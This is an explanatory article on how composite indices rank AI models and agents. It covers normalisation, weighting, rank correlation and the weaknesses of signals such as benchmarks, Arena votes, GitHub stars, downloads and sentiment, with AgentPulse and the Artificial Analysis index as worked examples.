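# Composite indices for ranking AI systems: weighting, circular validation and measurement scope

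## What a composite index of AI systems is

A composite index combines several measurements of each AI system into one number by a fixed rule, then ranks the systems by that number. Each measurement is called a signal, such as a test score, a download count or the average tone of posts about a product. A component is a signal or group of signals that has its own weight in the sum. Some indices rank models, which are the trained networks themselves, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. Others rank agents, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. An agent is a model wrapped in software that lets it use tools, run code and plan over many steps.

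### Why people want one number

The most obvious reason to build an index is that there are too many separate benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 evaluation reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. Different benchmarks also put different models first. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, published results for its new suite of nine evaluations in October, Claude Opus 5.5 came first on three and five other models split the remaining six. Anyone choosing a model from that table has to decide how much research physics matters relative to office paperwork. The makers of an index decide this once, using a rule that others can inspect and dispute.

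Single benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models score too close together for the benchmark to separate them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says this tends to happen within one to three years. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its index because it was saturated. Akhtar and colleagues compared the gap between the first and fifth models on each of 60 benchmarks with the statistical error in that gap, and rated 29 of the benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated.

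Benchmarks do lose their ability to tell top models apart, but whether half of them have lost it depends on how the error is estimated. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, the study replaced each test's size with its square root before estimating the error. A test with 1,000 questions therefore counts as if it had about 32, which makes a real gap between models more likely to be mistaken for noise. When the study used the full size instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although the order from most to least saturated remained similar.

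Two models also usually have no benchmark in common, so there is no shared score on which to compare them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about 19% of the 6,802 possible scores, even after they excluded every model with three scores or fewer.

A last reason, which applies mostly to agents, is that benchmark scores measure what a tool can do under test conditions, but not whether developers install it, whether anyone still maintains it, or what its users think of it. People who care about those things want a ranking that combines different kinds of evidence.

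### Where the method comes from, and its steps

Statisticians developed the method to rank countries, and university league tables also use it. The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It covers indices of things like competitiveness, innovation and sustainable development. One review had found more than 160 such indices by 2006.

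The debate over whether to build composite indices at all long predates AI rankings. The OECD Handbook describes two camps. Aggregators think a single summary figure can capture something real and attract attention that a table of thirty indicators never will. Non-aggregators would publish only the thirty indicators, because they regard the weights as arbitrary. The Handbook does not settle the matter, but one of its examples, gross domestic product, helps to show where the disagreement lies. GDP is also a weighted sum of unlike things, but few people call it arbitrary, because its weights are relative prices and economists have a theory of why prices are the right weights. Coding ability, physics and popularity with developers have no such prices. The non-aggregators' complaint therefore applies to AI indices with some force, and the most the makers of these indices can do is state the weights,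 justify them and show how changing them affects the results.

The Handbook sets out ten steps, from a theoretical framework to the presentation of results. Six of them, slightly regrouped, make up the core of any index:

1. Define what the number stands for. "The most capable model" and "the tool most developers rely on" are different quantities and call for different signals.

2. Select the signals that bear on it, and decide what to do about systems for which a signal is missing.

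3. Normalise the signals, which means converting them to a common scale. Nobody can usefully add a 60% pass rate to 3.7 million installs.

4. Weight the components, by giving each a multiplier.

5. Combine them, usually by adding the weighted components together. Addition lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another.

6. Test the result, both by varying the earlier choices to see whether the ranking holds and by comparing it with some outcome outside the index.

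The steps interact. For example, if the makers of an index decide at step 2 to give a zero to any agent with no public download count, any weight they later put on downloads penalizes every agent available only through a company's own website, however many customers the agent has.

### Three designs

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on a fixed set of nine evaluations. Artificial Analysis runs all nine on every model under the same conditions, so no scores are missing. At the October launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

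The Epoch Capabilities Index is a statistical scale fitted to patchy scores. Epoch AI gathers results from its own tests, public leaderboards and developers' reports, and estimates from the overlaps how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI's *Overview* put the number of benchmarks at 41 as of June 2026. The units are arbitrary: Epoch pins Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model falls where the fit places it. (Artificial Analysis now publishes a fitted scale as well, the Progress Index, alongside its weighted average.)

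*AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, April 2026) combines benchmark scores with usage and public sentiment to rank agents by how they perform in deployment as well as by what they can do. It is the easiest of the three indices to analyze because Gao, Wang and Yu published their formula, their validation tests and a list of weaknesses.

### AgentPulse in detail

The index covers 50 agents: 18 software development tools, 11 frameworks for building systems of several agents, 8 general-purpose agents, 7 that operate a web browser and 6 for research and analysis. ChatGPT is on the same list as LangGraph, a library that programmers use to build agents of their own. For each one the authors collect up to 18 signals, some every few minutes and some once a day, and boil them down to four factors, each running roughly from 0 to 1. The composite is

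AP = 0.35 B + 0.25 A + 0.20 S + 0.20 E

| Factor | Weight | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark performance (B) | 0.35 | Plain average of the agent's published scores on up to five benchmarks; 0.5 if it has none |
| Adoption (A) | 0.25 | GitHub stars (40%), package downloads (35%), VS Code installs (25%) |
| Community sentiment (S) | 0.20 | Average tone of posts and discussions about the agent |
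| Ecosystem health (E) | 0.20 | Number of contributors (30%), time since last update (30%), share of reported issues closed (20%), VS Code user rating (20%) |

The five benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs in open-source code), GAIA (general assistant tasks), WebArena (using websites), HumanEval+ (writing short programs) and TAU-bench (interacting with a user while using tools). B is the simple average of an agent's published scores, whether it has one or five, so two agents' values of B can be based on entirely different tests.

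The adoption factor uses logarithms because the raw counts range from zero to many millions. One input is the number of stars, which are similar to bookmarks, on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. The formula takes the base-10 logarithm of the star count (plus one, so that zero stars gives zero) and divides it by 5.5, so about 316,000 stars earns a full score. Downloads earn a full score at 10 million, using the higher of the counts from two big package registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Installs in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, earn a full score at 100 million. Cline, a coding agent that runs in VS Code, has 3.7 million installs. The logarithm of that is 6.57, which divided by 8 gives 0.82. A quarter of this, about 0.21, goes into Cline's adoption factor of 0.553.

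To measure sentiment, four language-analysis programs rate posts from Reddit, Hacker News, Bluesky and similar sites on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts count for more if they drew more engagement or came from sites that Gao and colleagues consider more credible. Nearly every agent's average over hundreds of mentions falls between −0.2 and 0.2, so Gao and colleagues multiply it by 2.5 and add 0.5 to spread the results out. Claude Code's sentiment factor of 0.580 therefore corresponds to an average tone of +0.03, which is nearly neutral. The open-source coding agent OpenHands has a factor of 0.883, which corresponds to +0.15. That 0.12 difference in average tone makes a difference of 0.06 on the composite, where the two agents are 0.07 apart.

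Ecosystem health covers whether an agent is being maintained. An agent updated today gets full credit for freshness, one last updated 30 days ago gets half, and one last updated 60 or more days ago gets none. The number of contributors is again scored on a logarithmic scale, with full marks at about a thousand people.

Four of the 18 signals (Docker pulls, Stack Overflow questions, depth of documentation and a measure of readiness for business use) are listed in the paper but appear in none of its equations, so only 14 affect the score. The paper deliberately leaves out price, arguing that agents charge in such different ways that a price factor would tilt the ranking towards open-source tools whatever their ability. It describes the weights as "a principled prior, not an empirical optimum" and gives benchmarks the largest because finishing tasks is the most direct evidence that an agent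 works. That supports ranking benchmarks first but hardly justifies a weight of 0.35 over 0.30 or 0.50.

Claude Code tops the published table of leading software engineering agents, with B = 0.824, A = 0.368, S = 0.580 and a composite of 0.602. The first three factors contribute

0.35 × 0.824 + 0.25 × 0.368 + 0.20 × 0.580 = 0.288 + 0.092 + 0.116 = 0.496

The table has no column for E, but dividing the remaining 0.106 by E's weight of 0.20 gives an ecosystem factor of about 0.53. Nearly half of Claude Code's score comes from benchmarks, and less than a sixth from adoption.

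The same subtraction can be used to check an index's arithmetic. It gives plausible ecosystem factors (E) for Cline (0.70) and OpenHands (0.35). For the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, it gives 1.05, but the formula cannot produce an E above 1. Rounding is too small to explain the excess. Either one of the toolkit's published figures is wrong or the toolkit was scored by a different rule from the published one.

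### Rank correlation

Much of the argument about an index comes down to how far two orderings agree: the composite against benchmarks alone, or the ranking before and after a change of weights. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It throws away the scores and keeps only the places. For each system, take the difference d between its place in one ordering and its place in the other, square it, and add up the squares. With n systems and no ties,

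ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Identical orderings give 1, exactly reversed ones give −1, and orderings with no relation to each other give something near 0.

Five agents from the AgentPulse tables will serve as an example. LangGraph stays out because it ties with the OpenAI Agents SDK on benchmarks.

| Agent | Composite | Place | Benchmark factor | Place | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
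| Claude Code | 0.602 | 1 | 0.824 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | 0.585 | 2 | 0.565 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.577 | 3 | 0.500 | 5 | 4 |
| OpenHands | 0.530 | 4 | 0.615 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.464 | 5 | 0.796 | 2 | 9 |

The squared rank differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (5 × 24) = 0.10. Among these five, the benchmark order is almost unrelated to the composite order, even though benchmarks carry the largest weight. Half of the 18 comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ranks second on benchmarks and last on the composite. Its adoption factor is 0.000 because the authors found no public repository, package or editor extension to count.

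With so few systems, though, ρ is unstable. The Agents SDK's 0.500 is the value the authors assign to agents with no published benchmark results, and removing that toolkit doubles ρ to 0.20. High values can also arise by chance, since a random ordering of five systems would match a given ordering with a ρ of 0.9 or higher about one time in 24.

Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Cline beats the Agents SDK by 0.008 and OpenHands beats Codex by 0.066, yet each counts as one place. Tied systems share the average of the places they occupy. The shortcut formula is then no longer exact, so analysts compute an ordinary correlation on the ranks instead. On AgentPulse, this matters for any comparison involving B, since every agent without a published benchmark score has the same value of 0.5.

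## Choosing what to measure and which signals to admit

Before collecting data, the makers of an index have to decide what a high score should mean. For AI systems, the four main candidates are capability (what a system can do in tests), adoption (how many people use it), user experience (what those people think of it) and maintenance (whether anyone is still fixing and updating it). AgentPulse has a factor for each, labelled B, A, S and E respectively.

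Ranking models by capability often gives a different order from ranking them by adoption. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on Aider's coding benchmark and cost $1.25 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4% with extended reasoning switched off and cost $3. Yet *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models, used Claude more. This one case probably overstates the gap between benchmarks and demand, because Gemini was newer and Google at first limited how much each developer could use it. Still, no single ranking of the two models could have been right about both capability and adoption.

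### Two measurement models

The makers also have to decide how the signals relate to what they want to measure. Statisticians distinguish between reflective and formative models, or in plainer terms, trait and parts models.

In the trait model, every signal is an effect of one underlying quantity, as the readings of several thermometers are effects of the temperature of the room. Write θ for the trait and x_j for signal j, with both on a standard scale:

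x_j = λ_j θ + e_j

Here λ_j is how strongly signal j responds to the trait, and e_j is error. If the errors are independent, the correlation between signals i and j is λ_i λ_j. Two benchmarks that each respond to ability with λ = 0.8 should therefore correlate at 0.64. When two signals disagree, at least one contains error, or the assumption of a single trait is wrong. Dropping a signal makes the estimate less precise but does not change what it estimates.

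In the parts model, the signals define the total, as rent and food are parts of a household's spending:

C = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + …

The parts of such an index need not correlate. If rent rises while food spending falls, neither figure is wrong. Disagreement between signals is likewise a fact about the system, and the weights determine how it affects the total. Dropping a part changes what the total measures.

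The Epoch Capabilities Index follows the trait model, since Epoch AI estimates one ability per AI model from many benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses a similar measure of capability to study how quickly models lose market share. AgentPulse follows the parts model, because Gao and colleagues chose its weights rather than estimating them.

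The test for admitting a signal also differs between the two models. A signal belongs in a trait model if it moves with the trait, and in a parts model if users of the index care about it for its own sake. Almost nobody cares about GitHub stars for their own sake. AgentPulse includes them as a stand-in for adoption, so even in a parts model it matters how well each signal tracks what it stands in for.

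### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores miss any system that nobody has tested. Only 11 of AgentPulse's 50 agents have a published score on SWE-bench Verified.

Developers can raise a score by training on material that resembles the test. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues trained versions of a model on different proportions of data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Increasing the proportion from 0% to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from the same kind of prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so most of the gain came from familiarity with one kind of question.

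Developers can also raise an agent's score by choosing which results to publish, because AgentPulse averages whatever scores are available. An agent with 0.80 on one benchmark and 0.50 on another gets 0.65, but it gets 0.80 if its developer never publishes the second result.

### Arena votes

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends on the difference between their scores. The scores measure what visitors to the site prefer, which overlaps with capability. But visitors may also reward an answer for being friendly or nicely laid out, and many cannot check whether a difficult answer is correct.

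Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million of these contests and found that Arena had let a few companies test several unreleased variants of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models.

Taking the highest of several variants' scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus some luck, so the highest one usually includes good luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average.

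Real variants also differ in quality, so a company has more to gain by choosing among them. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. The total gain is less clear. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures cannot both describe the same simulation, because testing more variants can only raise the expected maximum. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, as they point out. The experiment with identical copies is the most convincing part of their case because it requires no assumptions about anyone's motives.

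They asked Arena to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of about three private variants per company at a time. Arena made a different change in May 2025, when it began adjusting its default scores for style, such as the length and formatting of answers. This shifted scores enough that *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) added 59.2 points to older ones to make them comparable. Adjusting for style makes it harder to win votes with attractive formatting, but it does not stop companies from picking the luckiest of several variants.

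The top of the leaderboard has become more crowded. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found that between July 2024 and September 2026 the gap between first and tenth place shrank by 53%, and the gap between first and fiftieth by 66%. Gaining 20 points by chance therefore moves a model up more places than it did when Singh and colleagues wrote.

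### GitHub stars

Anyone with a GitHub account can star a project without using it. Some people star a project to bookmark it, and others to show their followers that they approve of it. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) describes an experiment that changed projects' star counts and found no impact on downloads.

Merchants also sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. Some developers trade them with each other, and some companies give gifts to people who star their project. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more projects within short periods. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that had probably run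 a campaign to get them.

Public data can't confirm that a given star is fake, so He and colleagues checked their method indirectly. By January 2025, 90% of the suspected projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This is good evidence that the method finds shady projects, but weaker evidence about the ones that survived. Among the surviving projects that the researchers classified by hand, AI projects were the largest group after spam and phishing, at 16.6%.

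The share of suspicious stars can be much higher for AI agent projects than GitHub's average. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 frameworks for building agents. It flagged a star if at least two of three things were true: the account was at most a week old, its profile was empty, or the project received 50 or more stars in the same hour. This flagged 27.7% of the stars of Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, and 16.8% of those of AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent. Flagged stars were not necessarily bought, because a viral product attracts many newcomers with empty profiles at once. AutoGPT went viral in April 2023 and gained 111,967 stars that month.

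AgentPulse takes the logarithm of star counts, so fake stars barely change a large project's score but can raise a small project's substantially. Stars account for a tenth of the composite. Removing all 30,655 flagged stars from AutoGPT's 182,405 would lower its composite by only about 0.0015. A project that bought a thousand stars to go from 100 to 1,100 would gain about 0.019, more than twice the 0.008 gap between Cline and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

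Counting the people who have contributed code is a useful check, because contributing takes work. LangChain, a widely used library for building applications on language models, has about 41 contributors for every 1,000 stars, while Langflow has fewer than 5 despite having more stars. This count is also biased towards libraries, whose users are programmers, over finished products, whose users have no reason to touch the code.

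### Package downloads and editor installs

A download count records requests for files, and one person or company can make any number of them. Lambert and Brand studied Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, where any request for a model's files counts as a download. An automated test that reloads a small model every hour adds 24 downloads a day, while a company that copies a large model to its own servers once and then serves a million customers adds one.

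Download counts heavily favour small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. By May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B had 108 million downloads, while DeepSeek-R1, which is about a thousand times larger, had 24.8 million. On OpenRouter, by contrast, DeepSeek's two flagship models processed as much as 75.6% of the tokens that leading open models handled in June 2025.

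Lambert and Brand's remedy is to divide a model's downloads by the tenth-highest count among models of similar size at the same age. Raw downloads are still good enough for some purposes. They show Chinese models overtaking American ones in 2025, as do the OpenRouter figures. But raw downloads are much worse for ranking two models of different sizes.

AgentPulse takes its downloads from PyPI and npm, where automated builds inflate the counts in the same way. It also uses installs of VS Code extensions, so a developer who tried a tool once counts as much as one who uses it all day. Installs also miss everyone who works in a terminal, a browser or a different editor, and only 11 of the 50 agents have a listing in the VS Code marketplace.

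Where an index gets its data can matter even more than what it counts. Researchers have tracked coding agents on GitHub through pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and commits (saved changes). *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that the two methods find almost entirely different agents. A ranking based on only one method would therefore leave out many agents that developers use.

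### OpenRouter tokens

Token counts from OpenRouter measure actual use more closely than stars or downloads do, because they count text that models read or wrote for customers. The platform's weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to Zhang, Zhang and Xu.

But OpenRouter's customers are unusual. About half of the tokens it classifies by topic are for programming. Its data leave out ChatGPT's app and other consumer products that developers run themselves, as well as large companies with negotiated contracts. In *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that about 83% of the tokens they analysed were in English. They call the platform "representative", but their list of limitations includes enterprise use and models that people run locally. Zhang, Zhang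 and Xu describe OpenRouter better, as showing what happens among buyers who can easily switch.

Token counts also measure the amount of text, not the number of users or completed tasks. Aubakirova and colleagues count a model's internal reasoning as output, so a model that reasons at length gets a higher count than one that reasons briefly on the same task. Giving a model away also raises its count. In late 2025, xAI's traffic shifted away from programming just as some consumer apps were offering its model for free. OpenRouter also has a service that picks a model automatically, so some tokens do not reflect a customer's choice.

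Combining token counts with another signal requires matching model names across sources. Raman and colleagues matched 213 of OpenRouter's 408 models to Arena's, covering 71.3% of the tokens. They avoided loose matching because a wrong match would credit one model's traffic to another. An index that required both signals would lose almost half of the models but less than a third of the traffic. The missing models are not a random sample, as they include early versions released under codenames and models that Arena never rated separately.

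### Sentiment

Sentiment scores miss satisfied users who never post, and AgentPulse's scores also miss everyone who writes in a language other than English. A single site, Bluesky, supplied 43.5% of the 15,000 texts that Gao and colleagues collected.

Averaging tone across topics can also hide what a buyer most needs to know. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, has a moderate overall score in AgentPulse, but when Gao and colleagues separated the posts by topic, it scored +0.11 for code quality and −0.12 for reliability.

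Promoters can flood the sites with praise, and AgentPulse's filter looks weak against this. It gives each text a quality score, of which originality makes up 30%, and excludes texts that score below 0.30. An exact copy of an earlier post scores 0 for originality but can easily pass on the other 70%. The 589 texts from Dev.to, a blogging site for programmers, averaged 0.037 for originality, yet the filter excluded fewer than 5% of them. It excluded 39 texts from the whole collection.

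### What AgentPulse's factor correlations show

Gao and colleagues published the rank correlations between their four factors across all 50 agents:

| | Adoption | Sentiment | Ecosystem health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Adoption | | −0.29 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment | | | 0.19 |

They conclude that the factors are largely complementary, with each adding information the others lack. This has some merit, because if benchmarks and adoption correlated at 0.95, the adoption factor would be almost redundant, and ranking agents by benchmarks alone would produce nearly the same list. Under the parts model, low correlations are not a problem.

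However, low correlation with the other factors cannot show that a factor adds useful information. A column of random numbers would have a correlation of about zero with the other factors, so it would count as the most complementary factor by this test. Each factor needs separate evidence that it measures what its name suggests.

Some of the low correlations may also come from how Gao and colleagues built the factors. Assigning 0.5 to agents without published benchmarks tends to pull the benchmark factor's correlations towards zero, and the zero adoption scores of closed products distort the adoption factor's correlations. Even without these problems, a sample of 50 agents gives only rough estimates. The correlation of 0.05 between benchmarks and adoption is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.32. The correlation of 0.61 between adoption and ecosystem health may be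 too high, since both factors use data from GitHub and VS Code, and an agent absent from both platforms scores low on both factors.

The other reading of the table is that there is no single quality of "being a good agent" to rank. The trait model gives a way to check. If one trait lay behind all four factors, each correlation would be the product of two λs. Multiplying the correlations for two separate pairs of factors would then always give λ_B λ_A λ_S λ_E, however one paired them up. The table gives

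- (B with A) × (S with E) = 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.01
- (B with S) × (A with E) = 0.27 × 0.61 = 0.16
- (B with E) × (A with S) = 0.37 × (−0.29) = −0.11

These estimates are noisy, but they are far apart, and one has the wrong sign. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of internal consistency, also suggests that the factors don't measure a single trait. With four factors and an average correlation of 0.20, it is (4 × 0.20) / (1 + 3 × 0.20) = 0.50. Researchers usually look for at least 0.70 before treating several measures as one trait.

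The table is therefore strong evidence against a common trait, but only weak evidence for the particular factors that Gao and colleagues chose. The two readings are compatible, since adoption and benchmarks may both matter to a buyer because they are different things. In that case, the total has no meaning apart from its weights, and a buyer with different priorities should want a different ranking. Gao and colleagues partly accept this. They describe AgentPulse as a method rather than the true order of agents, and they let users change the weights.

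The list of agents also affects the correlations. In an earlier version with 36 agents, sentiment and adoption had a weak positive correlation. Adding 14 agents changed it to −0.29. Gao and colleagues suggest that popular tools attract more criticism, but they admit they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. Some of the disagreement between factors may come from putting chatbots, coding tools and programming libraries on one list.

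A single underlying trait is more plausible when an index covers only capability. Zhang, Zhang and Xu found that their capability scale predicted demand about equally well when they built it from different sets of benchmarks. But a single capability score still leaves out some developers' consistent strengths and weaknesses. Raman and colleagues removed each developer's overall strength from its Arena scores and examined what remained in eight categories, such as mathematics and creative writing. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer scored consistently above or consistently below expectation in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently better at creative writing than its overall strength would predict.

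Gao and colleagues say their approach would be refuted if a survey found that developers' choice of tools correlated above 0.9 with benchmark scores alone. The 0.05 in the table would then suggest that stars, downloads and installs are a poor measure of which tools developers choose, rather than that adoption adds information.

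## Scaling and weighting the signals

Anyone building an index that adds star counts to benchmark scores has to put them on a common scale and decide how much each should count. The OECD Handbook treats normalisation and weighting as separate steps. In a weighted sum, though, doubling a signal's scale has the same effect on the ranking as doubling its weight, so choosing a scale also means choosing a weight.

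### Four normalisation methods

Min-max normalisation places each value between the bottom and the top of a range:

(x − min) / (max − min)

The makers can fix the minimum and maximum in advance or take them from the data, in which case the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1.

Z-scores measure how far a value lies from the average:

(x − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the values are. After this step, every signal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

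Logarithmic normalisation replaces each value with its logarithm, so going from 1,000 installs to 10,000 counts as much as going from 1 million to 10 million. Index makers then usually divide the logarithm by a maximum value. Rank normalisation keeps only the order of the systems.

Four imaginary coding tools come out like this:

| Installs | Min-max | Z-score | Logarithm, divided by 8 | Rank, scaled to 0–1 |
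|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | −0.65 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | −0.65 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 1.72 | 0.88 | 1 |

Min-max scaling and z-scores bunch three of the four tools near the bottom because the other tool is so popular. Taking logarithms spreads them out. Ranking treats the gap of 1,000 installs between the bottom two tools as equal to the gap of 9 million between the top two. The right treatment depends on what the signal stands for. If the index is meant to reflect how many people a tool serves, 9 million installs is a far bigger difference than 1,000.

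Min-max scaling can also exaggerate small differences. If every model scores between 88% and 90% on a saturated benchmark, scaling by the observed minimum and maximum stretches those two percentage points across the whole range from 0 to 1, even though much of the difference is noise.

### How a scale acts as a weight

Suppose an index gives 50% each to two independent signals, both already between 0 and 1. The first has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the second 0.20. The variance of the index (the square of its standard deviation) is

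0.5² × 0.05² + 0.5² × 0.20² = 0.000625 + 0.010000 = 0.010625

The first signal supplies about 6% of the variance in the composite score and the second about 94%, so the composite ranking is nearly the same as the second signal's. Converting both signals to z-scores would make the split even, as would keeping the original scales and weighting the first signal at 80% and the second at 20%.

Fixed endpoints have the same effect. Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues (2024), in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, examined the European Union's Digital Economy and Society Index, which ranks member states on 33 indicators, including the share of businesses that use AI. The scale for that indicator ran up to 75%, but the leading country, Denmark, had reached 24%, so no country scored above 32 out of 100. Without changing the data or the stated weights, the researchers lowered the top of the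 scale to 39%, which nearly doubled every country's score on this indicator. Denmark overtook Finland for first place, and two other pairs of countries swapped places.

AgentPulse's adoption factor also has hidden weights. Its formula gives stars, downloads and installs stated weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, but it divides their logarithms by different ceilings (5.5, 7 and 8). A tenfold increase therefore adds 0.40 / 5.5 = 0.073 to the factor for stars, 0.050 for downloads and 0.031 for installs. By this measure, the effective weight is 47% for stars and 20% for installs.

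The multiplier on sentiment matters more. The simplest way to convert an average tone to a 0–1 scale is to multiply it by 0.5 and add 0.5. Nearly all agents' sentiment factors would then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and sentiment could move the composite by about 0.04. With the multiplier of 2.5 that Gao and colleagues chose, the factor covers the full 0–1 range and can move the composite by 0.20, five times as much, at the same stated weight of 20%. With the simpler conversion, OpenHands's lead over OpenAI Codex would shrink from 0.066 to about 0.017. Spreading the values out is reasonable, since a factor on which every agent scores about 0.5 barely affects the ranking. But choosing the multiplier, like choosing the weight, is a decision about how much sentiment should count.

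A third case comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. One of its evaluations, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess on which the gap between two players predicts how often each will win. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* converts the rating with

(Elo − 500) / 2000

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. A 200-point gap, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about three comparisons in four, becomes 0.10. At a weight of 15% this is worth 1.5 points on the 100-point index, more than the one-point gap between the top two models at the October launch. Dividing by 1,500 would make it worth 2 points, as if the weight had risen to 20%. The 500, by contrast, hardly matters. Lowering it to 300 would add 1.5 points to every model that is not at a cut-off and leave their order alone. Artificial Analysis reserves the right to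 update these constants as models improve, and any change to the 2,000 would be a change of weight.

### Choosing the weights

Most composite indices use equal weights. These are easy to explain, and nobody can accuse the makers of tuning them to favour a particular system. But the OECD Handbook warns that equal weights can hide the lack of any reason for choosing them. Their effect also depends on how the makers divide up the signals. If every signal has the same weight, a benchmark included twice counts twice, and the category with the most signals has the most weight in the index.

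The second method is to ask experts. In one version, called budget allocation, each expert distributes a fixed number of points, such as 100, among the components. This lets the weights reflect the purpose of the index, which cannot be determined statistically. The Handbook says budget allocation works for at most 10 to 12 components, because experts struggle to keep more than that in mind.

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index is an example of weights set by judgement. It gives four categories 25% each and divides each category unequally among nine evaluations:

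| Category | Evaluation | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce reports and other files for multi-week business projects |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out workflows across simulated business apps |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Make changes to open-source projects that a maintainer would accept |
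| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete technical tasks by typing commands |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Complete research tasks by typing commands |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answer factual questions (10%) and avoid false answers (5%) |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer expert questions from many subjects |

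Under these weights, one percentage point on FrontierCode counts as much as 1.5 points on HLE-Diamond. Individual questions also count very differently. CritPt's hard subset has 40 physics problems, so consistently solving one more adds a quarter of an index point, and consistently solving four more could close the gap between first and second place. One more correct answer among AA-Omniscience's 3,000 questions adds about a three-hundredth of a point for accuracy.

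Using the hard subset is also a scaling decision. Artificial Analysis made the subset by dropping 30 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, which left 40 of the original 70. A model that solves ten more of those 40 than a rival leads by 25 percentage points on the subset but by 14 on the full set. Using the subset therefore makes each difference count 1.75 times as much at the same 10% weight.

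Experts' judgements can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis gave its four categories equal weights in January 2026. In June it raised the weight of agentic tasks to 34% and cut the general category to 18% to emphasise agentic work. In October it returned to equal weights, with a partly different set of evaluations.

The category scores help readers who disagree with the weights. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of language-model designs, calculates them for individual models. Mistral Large 4 gets 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, which average to its total of 26. A programmer would probably give more weight to the coding score, and an office manager to the knowledge-work score.

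Principal components analysis takes the weights from the data instead. It finds the weighted sum of the standardised signals that varies most between systems, for a fixed sum of squared weights. Signals that rise and fall together get larger weights than signals that vary independently. This suits the trait model, in which signals ought to agree, but in a parts model it gives a component less weight for being different. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, say few index makers use it, because the weights don't reflect how important each signal is supposed to be and are hard to explain.

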